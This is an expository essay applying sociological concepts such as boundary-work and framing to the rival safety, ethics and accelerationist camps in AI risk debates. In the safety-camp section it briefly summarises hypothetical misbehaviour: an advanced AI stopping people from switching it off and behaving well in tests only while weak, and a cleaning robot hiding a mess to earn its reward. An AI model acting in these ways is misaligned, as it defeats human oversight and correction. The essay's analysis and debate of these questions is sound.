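# How rival camps in AI risk debates draw boundaries and compete for credibility

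## The concepts used to study how experts compete for authority

Disputes over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are partly disputes over who is competent to judge those risks. The researchers, company executives, investors and campaigners involved fall roughly into three camps. The safety camp worries mainly about catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and human extinction. The ethics camp worries mainly about problems with AI already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour conditions, weak accountability and the power held by a few companies. Accelerationists believe that faster AI development does more good than harm, and they oppose most new regulation of it. Sociologists and communication scholars have studied similar contests in other fields for decades, and they describe them with a small set of concepts.

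The division into three camps is rough. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), an academic work on evaluating AI, describes an ethics community and a safety community that often oppose each other, although some of their concerns overlap. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP, covers "doomers", accelerationists and a cautious middle group of large technology companies, but omits the ethics camp. McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, rejects the picture of two opposing sides.

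In an exchange in September 2026, each camp attacked the other's credibility. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving the AI company Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". David Sacks, an investor, former White House AI adviser and prominent accelerationist, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, took the safety side. He traced much of the hostile reaction to accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House, though he also found loud critics with no known ties. He concluded that the charge of a paid campaign applied as much to the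 accusers as to the people they accused.

The ethics camp objected to both. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, called the belief in coming superintelligence a cult and its adherents "kooks". Coxon had made a claim about AI, but the replies were mostly about who had prompted him to make it, who backed his critics, and who had made any of them an expert.

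### Boundary-work

The American sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this kind of argument "boundary-work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). Philosophers and sociologists had tried for more than a century to find the feature that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper, for example, proposed falsifiability, meaning that evidence could in principle refute a scientific theory. By the early 1980s many scholars thought the search had failed. Gieryn pointed out that people still distinguish science from non-science every day. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds physicists but not psychics. He asked how people make this distinction and what they gain from it.

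Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for the way scientists publicly emphasize certain characteristics of science, such as its methods or values, to exclude some other activity from it. They do this to gain authority, which brings jobs, money and freedom from interference. Gieryn expected physicians, artists and people in rival specialties within one science to argue in the same way.

His first case is John Tyndall (1820–1893), who lectured to the public at the Royal Institution in London. Scientists in Victorian Britain had few paid posts and poor facilities, and Tyndall wanted public money for research and a place for science in education. The Church was an obstacle because it had power over schools and universities, and the government turned to it for national days of prayer against cattle plague in 1865 and cholera in 1866. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, clergymen credited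 the country's prayers. Tyndall backed an experiment, never carried out, in which the nation would pray for the patients of one hospital and investigators would compare death rates before and after. He argued against the clergy that science was empirical, because scientists check their theories against facts. He also called it sceptical of authority, free of emotion, and useful in ways that religion, though comforting, was not.

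Engineers and mechanics were a different obstacle. Many Britons believed that self-taught craftsmen had built the railways and the spinning machines without help from science, in which case the state had little reason to pay scientists. So Tyndall changed his description of science, now calling it theoretical and pure. He argued that a scientist looked behind the facts for causes, whereas a brewer knew from experience what worked but could not explain why a batch went sour. He also argued that scientists sought knowledge while mechanics worked for money, and that science deserved support as culture, like Homer's *Iliad*, whatever its uses.

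Gieryn suggests two reasons for the appeal to purity. One is that William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often argued that industrialists who profited from research would pay for it themselves. The other is that Oxford and Cambridge, which educated the governing class, were more likely to admit a subject that trained the mind than one that made money. The method did not always work. Tyndall advised the Board of Trade on lighthouses from 1866, lost the argument to the engineers, and resigned in protest in 1882.

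In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists and anatomists both claimed to be scientists. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs, one for each mental faculty, and that an expert could read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. The public regarded George Combe, their leading local advocate, as a scientist until at least 1820. The city's anatomists wanted to exclude him from science, and Gieryn gives several motives. Phrenology threatened their reputations. It also disrupted the university's division of labour, which assigned the study of the mind to moral philosophers. And Combe explained piety by the size of an organ for "veneration", which might have turned the Church against scientists in general.

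The anatomists and their allies described science as separate from religion, limited to testable claims and judged only by trained experts, while Combe described it as limitless and open to all. Combe held that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men than in women. The philosopher William Hamilton tested this and found it larger in women. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. When Hamilton asked him to name one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology, Combe replied that the experts had made up their minds beforehand. He told his audiences to observe nature for themselves and compared himself with Galileo. The anatomists won. Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. Physiological psychologists later adopted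 some phrenological ideas but excluded the phrenologists.

Gieryn's last case was still in the news when he wrote. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was using American research to build its military strength, and in August 1982 the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences responded in September. Its members wanted scientists to keep publishing freely and wanted more public money for science.

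The panel described university research as basic when it discussed secrecy. It argued that such research yields knowledge rather than recipes for hardware, so the serious leaks had to come from equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. When it discussed funding, it argued that America's technological lead depends on that same research. Gieryn does not call this a contradiction, since basic knowledge can become applied knowledge over time. But the panel distinguished sharply between basic and applied research where doing so kept censors out, and blurred the distinction where it might have cost scientists their funding.

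Gieryn derived three goals of boundary-work from these cases, and later writers treat them as types. *Expansion* claims authority over a domain that others hold, as Tyndall did with the Church. *Expulsion*, which Gieryn called monopolization in 1983, excludes rivals by casting them as unscientific, cultish, corrupt or unserious, as the anatomists did with Combe. *Protection of autonomy* keeps outsiders such as regulators from controlling a field's work, as the Academy panel aimed to do.

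Expulsion is the easiest to find in the AI dispute. The notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the podcast that Bender presents with the sociologist Alex Hanna, mention "AI safety" grifters, with the field's name in quotation marks. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Goertzel, an AI researcher, granted that Coxon was technically accomplished and probably sincere. But where news reports had presented an alarmed programmer, Goertzel described a "long-time AGI doomer" whose network had planned the publicity. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a person in every area.) Ball called Coxon a junior researcher. Goertzel thus found fault with Coxon's independence and Ball with his rank, and Gieryn's cases would lead one to expect this kind of variation.

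Expansion occurs when people treat skill at building AI models as skill at predicting the models' effects on civilisation. Ball complains that journalists allowed this after Coxon's resignation because they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He may be right, but that depends on how much building models helps with predicting their effects, and calling it expansion does not settle that. The argument that existing liability law can replace new regulation counts as protection of autonomy when it comes from AI developers or their investors, because it would leave control of the work where it is now. It was one of nine lines of attack that Johnston identified after collecting and sorting more than 10,000 posts from the backlash.

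### Credibility contests

Tyndall's and Combe's audiences mostly could not check what they heard. Gieryn (1998), in *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, argues that this is normal, and that the authority of science depends less on methods and instruments than on what happens to claims outside the laboratory, in courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms. People there decide whom to believe using what he calls cultural maps, which separate science from pseudoscience, ideology, faith and nonsense. A credibility contest is a public dispute in which rival claimants to expertise offer different maps, each trying to be believed and to discredit the others. Gieryn's later examples include cold fusion, organic farming and two occasions when the US Congress drew a line between natural and social science.

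One such contest ran through the autumn of 2026 between the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI will destroy humanity, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the danger seriously. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker replied in an open letter, where he argued that such debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth and set out his case on AI. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed about debates, called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels. In November, Pinker published the essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), and in its subtitle he promised readers "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". That phrase is a small cultural map that separates a respectable concern from an unreasonable one.

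Credentials are only one source of authority. The sociologist Steven Epstein studied how AIDS activists in the United States gained a say in the design of drug trials during the late 1980s and early 1990s. Activists taught themselves the vocabulary of virology and trial statistics until researchers had to argue with them on technical points. They could also claim to represent patients, without whom no trial could go ahead. And they took sides in an existing dispute among researchers over whether to run tidy trials with narrow entry rules or looser ones closer to ordinary medical practice. Activists eventually sat on official committees. One drawback Epstein recorded was that the activists who had become lay experts drifted away from those who had not.

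Shapin (1995), in *Here and Everywhere*, a review of the sociology of scientific knowledge, cited Epstein's work together with Sheila Jasanoff's research on boundary-work inside government. Her 1990 study examined the scientists who advise US regulatory agencies. An agency deciding whether a pesticide is safe enough to sell has to judge both the evidence and how much risk is acceptable. These questions are mixed together, and whoever sorts them decides who gets to answer each one. Those classed as science go to the advisers, whose answers opponents then find hard to attack, while those classed as policy stay with the officials. *Boundary work*, a short account of this literature, calls the sorting strategic. Jasanoff found that both regulators and advisers do it, and that advice tends to work better when they negotiate the line between science and policy than when they insist on a strict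 separation.

Anyone who legislates on AI has to do the same sorting. Ball reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. A legislator owes that number some deference if it is a scientific estimate, and much less if it is one person's hunch. In either case, how to respond to a 10 per cent chance is a political question.

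### Frames

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects some aspects and makes them easier to notice, understand and remember. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) distinguished four functions of frames: defining a problem, diagnosing its cause, making a moral judgment and suggesting a remedy. In his example, American journalists during the cold war presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral offence and US support for the other side as the solution.

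Entman illustrates the power of framing with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of those asked, 72 per cent chose the first. When the researchers described the same programmes by the number of deaths, so that 400 people would certainly die under the first, 22 per cent chose it.

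The headline and subheading of Ball's article in the British magazine *Prospect* perform all four functions. The headline is "We're all going to die, but not from AI". The subheading adds that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is a story imposed by the AI industry itself", and that it is time to challenge that story.

- **Problem:** a story about AI, and not AI itself.
- **Cause:** the AI industry.
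- **Moral judgment:** the word "imposed", which casts the public as the victim of something it did not choose.
- **Remedy:** to challenge the story.

Sacks's frame, in the headline of Hallas's report, overlaps with this one. The problem is "panic", the cause is again the large AI companies, and "ploy" expresses the judgment. The headline contains no remedy, but Entman allows for frames that lack one or more of the functions. A critic of the AI industry and an ally of it both blame the large AI companies, though they would draw opposite conclusions about regulation. Entman also stresses what frames leave out, and neither headline includes anything that would help a reader judge whether advanced AI is dangerous.

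Framing affects credibility through vocabulary. Entman observes that once most people accept a term, a speaker who uses a different one may seem less credible or fail to get the point across. That gives each camp a reason to fight over words such as "doomer" and "safety". Entman also cautions that a frame in a text may not influence readers, who bring their own beliefs, and this caution applies to any study of headlines.

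### Boundary objects

A boundary object helps people work together, unlike boundary-work, which divides them. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, took the idea from the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Joseph Grinnell, its first director, wanted evidence for theories about how the environment limits a species' range. His patron, Annie Alexander, wanted a representative collection of Californian animals and cared little for the theory. Amateur collectors liked camping and conservation, and trappers wanted to be paid.

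The groups involved in the museum never agreed on what it was for, and they did not need to. They shared specimens, field notes and California itself, which each group could use in its own way. The collectors' maps of the state showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps had the same outline but were shaded to show ecological "life zones". A boundary object is loose enough to suit the needs of several groups and firm enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. Each group defines it more specifically for its own use. Star and Griesemer conclude that people can cooperate without consensus. Grinnell made this easier by setting strict rules for labelling and preserving animals, which told collectors how to do the work without explaining his reasons.

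The term "AI safety" looks like a candidate for a boundary object. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) sets out a simple conception under which any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems belongs to the field. Many AI safety researchers would probably agree with this if asked, but in practice people often treat some of this research as marginal to the field or outside it. The term therefore has a loose common meaning and narrower local ones, as the map of California did. However, the collectors and biologists at Berkeley used their maps to build a museum. If the camps only argue over "AI safety" and don't use it to build anything together, the term is a boundary object in a weak sense at best.

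### The objection from relativism

Gieryn tells the story of the Edinburgh phrenologists without saying that they were wrong. Many critics think this leaves out the most important fact. The bumps of the skull do not reveal character, Hamilton's measurements counted against Combe, and an account of the anatomists' professional interests would read much the same if phrenology had been true. An analyst who treats AI the same way may turn the question of whether a technology could kill people into a catalogue of everyone's tactics. Gieryn's conclusion that no stable criteria separate science from non-science adds to this risk, because a hasty reader can take it to mean that no claim is better than another.

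Sociologists of science deliberately treat true and false beliefs alike, because the truth of a belief does not by itself explain why people hold it. The public has often rejected true claims and accepted false ones. The analysis explains whom people believe without settling who is right, and it does not require anyone to be lying. Gieryn wrote that nobody could accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the Academy panel of bad faith, because science really is both pure and applied, theoretical and empirical, and each of them chose the accurate description that helped their case. People can still test a particular claim, as Hamilton did, even though there is no single test for science as a whole.

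*Scientific Demarcation And Metascience* (2006) makes a narrower criticism that is harder to answer. It accepts that boundary-work can have practical uses when institutions are challenged, but argues that the boundaries often serve the concerns of scientific institutions more than the practice of science. If so, a group's position inside or outside a well-defended boundary is poor evidence of the quality of its work.

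Even if Goertzel is right about Coxon's network and Johnston is right about the industry ties of Coxon's critics, neither finding shows whether self-improving AI would escape human control, or whether regulation would do more harm than good. But a legislator who cannot check a forecast has to decide how far to trust the forecaster, and the forecaster's interests, associates and past record are fair evidence for that decision, whichever camp the forecaster belongs to.

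## How the safety, ethics and accelerationist camps define themselves and one another

The three camps' different histories explain much of what their members count as evidence. The safety camp began with arguments about machines that did not yet exist, while the ethics camp began by measuring machines already in use. The accelerationists began on Twitter, partly as a joke mocking effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good and provides much of the safety camp's funding.

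### The safety camp

The safety camp grew out of a circle of technology enthusiasts who met in the 1990s on a mailing list called Extropians. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, describes their early view of AI as techno-optimism and gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of halting AI development. In about 1998, Yudkowsky declared that reaching the Singularity "as fast as possible" was the "Interim Meaning of Life". He argued that people were suffering and that the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines smarter than people transform the world, would solve their problems. By 2001 he was working on how to design a benevolent AI, but he never found an answer that satisfied him.

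The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the safety camp's argument its standard form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). People dominate other animals through intelligence rather than strength, so much more intelligent machines could come to dominate people. Such a machine would not necessarily care about human welfare, because a very capable system could in principle pursue almost any goal. Almost any goal would also give it reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, even if it did not hate them. Bostrom added that a machine might behave well in tests only because it was still too weak to do otherwise, so good test results would prove little.

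Many computer scientists found Bostrom's worry about superintelligence too remote from the systems they built. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, restated the worry in terms of ordinary machine learning. Its main example is a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess because its reward depends on seeing no mess. It might need more supervision than people have time to give, try something dangerous while learning, or fail in a building unlike the one where it was trained. None of these problems requires superintelligence, so researchers could work on them without accepting Bostrom's argument. The paper helped make safety research a respectable part of machine learning. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic.

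The safety camp's institutions still differ from those of an ordinary academic field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared research on AI safety and AI ethics and found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to safety. They assembled 1,780 safety papers by combining an earlier review with papers from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including AI companies, university centres, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. Much of the newest safety work appears first as preprints or on blogs such as LessWrong, which gives outsiders an easy reason to distrust it.

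As the safety camp presents it, its strongest case does not require disaster to be likely. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a campaigning group founded in 2014, wrote that no natural law prevents machines from matching the best people at almost any task, and that many companies openly aim to build such machines. FLI conceded that it might be wrong about how soon they would arrive, but said the consequences would be profound if it was right. The safety camp adds that losing control could be irreversible, so society might not get to learn from the mistake. Critics can accept this reasoning and still reject the conclusion if they think the probability is negligible.

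The safety camp tends to dismiss its critics for failing to engage with this argument. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists complaints that the safety and ethics camps make about each other. People in the safety camp object that their critics use pejoratives such as "spicy autocorrect" for language models and do not consider what the models could become. Some worry that working only on algorithmic harms may be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Others have called the ethics camp's concerns "pet issues" or a fight over status. People who make these remarks are treating the harm from biased systems, and the expertise of those who study it, as minor, though they are not disputing that the harm exists.

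### The ethics camp

Some of the earliest work in AI ethics was abstract. According to Public Seminar (2024), philosophers asked whether a computer could make ethical decisions, whether a machine could do the calculations utilitarianism requires, and whether advanced AI should have rights. Software engineers had a separate ethical tradition concerned with "safety critical" programs, whose failure could affect human lives.

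The present ethics camp took shape when researchers and journalists began to measure how working systems treated different groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined a score that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been labelled higher risk. The score's maker replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Researchers then proved that an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates, so choosing between them is a moral decision. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates were as high as 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

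Buolamwini and Gebru presented their study in 2018 at the first meeting of the conference now called FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). Another conference, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), began the same year. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 937 FAccT papers and 833 AIES papers published by July 2025. The ethics camp draws on critical theory and the social study of science and technology, as well as research on bias.

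The camp's best-known text is the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (credited as "Shmargaret Shmitchell"). They argued that a large language model strings words together according to patterns in its training text, without reference to meaning. They also warned that such models use a lot of energy, absorb the prejudices of the web, and write so fluently that readers are tempted to see a mind behind the words. In *Stochastic Parrots* (2026), Bender recalls that Google turned the paper into "an enormous news story" by firing her co-authors. Google said Gebru had resigned. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

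The ethics camp's strongest argument is that the harms it studies are already happening, so researchers can measure them, victims can describe them, and regulators can identify the company that caused them. The camps also weigh harm differently. Bristow and colleagues associate the safety camp with broadly utilitarian values, which count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, and the ethics camp with giving priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Even if the camps agreed on every forecast, they might spend a research budget differently.

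### The pause letter and the reply

The two camps had argued for years, but the public mostly learned of it in March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and FLI responded with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. It proposed that labs and independent experts use the pause to write safety protocols, with outside auditors, that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

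The letter also proposed new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research. FLI described a race to build "digital minds" that nobody could understand or reliably control. It asked whether society should let machines spread propaganda or automate all jobs, and whether it should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It said such decisions should not belong to "unelected tech leaders".

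By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed. A few early signatures were fake, including those of Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and the Chinese president Xi Jinping. FLI said these had been added maliciously, and it tightened its checks.

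The quarrel with the ethics camp started with a footnote in FLI's letter. The letter's first sentence stated that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research", and the footnote cited the Stochastic Parrots paper first. Its authors objected. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and served the supporters of FLI, whose major donors include the Musk Foundation. She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that citing someone did not imply that they endorsed the letter.

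The citation had some basis. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted a week before the letter, the paper warned that applications made to mimic humans "bring risk of extreme harms". But the warning was about convincing imitations of people harming society and particular groups, not about machines outwitting their makers. FLI used the paper's authority to support a claim about human-competitive intelligence that the paper had not made.

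On 31 March the four published a reply through DAIR. They agreed with several of FLI's proposals, including watermarking, which they had recommended in 2021, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported three dangers that they said deserved attention first. They argued that companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to make products that enriched a few people. They also said that synthetic media were reproducing oppression and polluting the supply of information, and that power was becoming more concentrated, which made inequality worse.

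The reply also attacked FLI's philosophy and its account of what causes AI's disruption. In the extract that Axbom (2023) reproduced, the reply called FLI a "longtermist" organisation whose ideal future contained enhanced posthumans and trillions of digital people. (Longtermism holds that the interests of people in the far future should count heavily in decisions made now.) It also objected to treating AI as an agent, because "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". Where FLI had written of helping society cope with the disruption AI would cause, the reply described the race to build larger models as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", which people could make differently. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* summarises the proposed remedy as regulation for transparency and accountability and against exploitative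 labour practices.

In FAQs published the same day, FLI denied neglecting present harms, cited its support for the European Union's AI Act, and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive". This did not persuade other critics. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, said that FLI's focus "distracts from" enforcement needed immediately.

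The two documents are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Both called for regulation, and both objected to letting a few technology leaders decide for everyone. Their main factual dispute was whether AI would become powerful enough to be dangerous in itself. Models have since advanced far beyond GPT-4, which weakens the reply's treatment of powerful AI as imaginary but does not show that people will lose control of it. The reply's description of FLI's longtermism is expulsion, since FLI's hopes for the distant future have no bearing on whether GPT-4's successors are safe. But its point about accountability would matter even if everything FLI feared were true, because lawmakers who come to think of AI as an independent force may hesitate to hold its makers liable.

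### The "schism" and TESCREAL

Journalists who covered the exchange often described a split between AI safety and AI ethics. In a July 2023 blog post that OODA Loop excerpted, Bender rejected the word "schism" as "ahistorical" because the two groups had never been one. She argued that the word also obscured a body of research that had developed independently.

Bender is right that the safety and ethics camps did not split from one group. The safety camp has its origins in a mailing list of futurists and the ethics camp in a conference on algorithmic fairness, and the two had little in common. Bristow and colleagues likewise trace the camps to different disciplines that had often barely interacted. But Bender also wrote that the safety camp's fears were inspired by "fantasies" while the ethics camp addressed "actual harms", wording that puts the safety camp outside serious discussion. If any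 two camps did split from one group, they are the safety camp and the accelerationists, as Yudkowsky's early writing suggests.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed that idea into a theory. In 2023 they coined TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements. DAIR's *TESCREAL* lists them as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance humans through technology, and cosmists want intelligence to spread through space. The rationalist community formed around Yudkowsky's writing about how to reason well.

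In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the motivation for companies' heavy spending on AGI comes from a set of values rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that eugenicists' racist, classist and ableist attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. On their account, the quarrel between the safety camp and the accelerationists matters little. Torres concludes that the futures imagined by effective altruists and effective accelerationists are "more or less identical".

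The theory has a historical basis, since many of the same people and ideas recur. Its opponents question what follows from that. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan describes the beliefs as only loosely connected and asks whether the label "actually tell[s] us anything". Bristow and colleagues report the objection that the label merges distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. They add that even critics of TESCREAL are unsure how many AI developers hold these views. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, they distinguish the general *concept* of AI safety from particular *conceptions* of it, one of which gives AGI a grand role in human history. Someone could reject that conception and still want tests for dangerous models.

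TESCREAL may help explain why wealthy people chose to pursue AGI at all, but it is a poor guide for a legislator considering a limit on training, because it groups people who would vote for the limit with people who would spend heavily to defeat it. Proving that an idea descends from eugenics also does not show that it is false.

### The accelerationists

Accelerationists defined themselves from the start partly by whom they opposed. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the public launch of effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", to a May 2022 tweet by a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In a March 2023 Twitter conversation, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *Twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon explained the name: "EA was a popular movement, and we decided to troll them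 a bit." Another participant contrasted e/acc's faith in competition and capitalism with giving control of civilisation to "a few hall monitors".

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) also offered a theory, which they called a "physics-first view", in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, posted on 10 July. They started from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, in which matter far from equilibrium rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings. They argued that life emerged through this process, and treated civilisation and markets as its continuation. This makes growth look like part of nature. The argument is weak where it moves from what happens to what ought to happen, because cancers and empires also draw energy from their surroundings, and physics gives no reason to prefer one kind of growth to another.

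The investor Marc Andreessen made a more conventional case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that economic growth comes only from more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations are shrinking in developed countries and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth indefinitely. He believes "everything good is downstream of growth". He also argues that free markets are the best way to produce technology because prices collect information that no central planner could gather, and cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, while the rest goes to society.

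Andreessen then applies this to AI, which he calls a universal problem solver. He argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war, so slowing it would lead to more deaths. He calls these preventable deaths "a form of murder".

He makes a strong moral point that delay has victims, who are easy to overlook because nobody can name them. His opponents accept more of this argument than he acknowledges. FLI, for example, wrote that humanity could enjoy "a flourishing future with AI". But calling delay "murder" assumes that faster development would save more people than it killed, which the safety camp disputes. Nordhaus's estimate doesn't resolve the ethics camp's objection either, because society as a whole can gain from a technology while the losses fall on people who gain little.

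Andreessen had made a policy case four months earlier in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI has no goals of its own and that fear of it killing everyone is a category error. He compared the movement for regulation to the coalition behind Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned for the laws and bootleggers profited from them. He cast as bootleggers the executives who wanted rules that would keep out competitors. His greatest worry was that China would dominate AI. He wanted large companies, start-ups and open-source developers to be free to build AI, without government protection for any of them.

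The accelerationists' political case in 2026 was much the same. In *The AI factions*, a guide to AI politics, Gage (2026) says they believe that AI brings abundance, that regulation "entrenches incumbents and helps China", and that one federal law should override the states' laws. Some people in the ethics camp share the worry about incumbents, suspecting large companies of welcoming rules that smaller ones cannot afford. The argument about China is harder to assess. FLI replied in 2023 that six months was too short for a rival to catch up, but that does not address restrictions lasting for years. Investors would profit from the freedom they ask for, which is a reason to check their claims carefully.

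In a section of the manifesto headed "The Enemy", Andreessen wrote that society had suffered six decades of "mass demoralization" under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and the precautionary principle, which holds that people should prove a new technology safe before using it. He said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. But Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* quotes him accusing people who hold these ideas of embracing a "nihilistic wish" for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death".

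Andreessen mainly accuses his opponents of opposing life, whereas the safety camp mainly accuses its opponents of failing to understand the technology. He also challenges the standing of experts in general, quoting the physicist Richard Feynman's line that science is "the belief in the ignorance of experts". The phrenologist George Combe similarly bypassed experts, but he trusted his audiences to judge by what they saw, while Andreessen trusts builders and markets.

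### The labels

Each camp has names for the others. *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI that followed the pause letter, used "doomers" and "doomsayers" for people who had outdone "AI optimists" at framing the debate. The notes for the e/acc founders' appearance on the podcast Moment of Zen include the line "doomerism has an unpriced opportunity cost of upside". Unlike the label alone, the full line contains an argument about the benefits lost through caution.

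| Label | Who uses it | Of whom | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomer | Accelerationists, some AI developers, journalists and members of the ethics camp | People who think advanced AI may well destroy humanity | The fear comes from temperament and not from evidence |
| Decel (short for "decelerationist") | Accelerationists | Anyone who wants to slow or regulate AI | They oppose progress itself |
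| TESCREAL | Gebru, Torres and others in the ethics camp | The safety camp and the accelerationists together | One ideology, with roots in eugenics, lies behind both |
| Hype | Mainly the ethics camp | AI companies and the safety camp | They exaggerate what AI can do, which helps to sell it |
| Denier | Some people in the safety camp | People who dismiss catastrophic risk | They refuse to face evidence, like those who deny climate change |

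Several of these labels lump two of the three camps together. "TESCREAL" groups the safety camp with the accelerationists, while "decel" and Andreessen's list of enemies group the safety camp with the ethics camp. "Denier" can cover both an ethics researcher who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy and an investor who thinks it will be harmless. In Gieryn's terms, each camp draws the public a map with itself on one side and both rivals on the other.

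Disputes over "hype" extend to what counts as artificial intelligence. Bender (2026) argues that the name was a marketing term from the beginning. When John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed the Dartmouth summer project of 1956, they needed a name that would unite their varied problems and appeal to a funder. They also wanted to distance themselves from Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field of cybernetics, so if Bender is right, AI began with boundary-work.

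### How well three camps describe the dispute

Bristow and colleagues call the division between ethics and safety a "false binary". They grant that the camps differ, and think they differ most deeply over how likely AI is to escape human control. Many in the safety camp expect this to become possible eventually if technology keeps developing, while people in the ethics camp consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Disagreements about urgency, money and even good faith follow from this, because someone who thinks a danger is imaginary will look for another reason that others talk about it.

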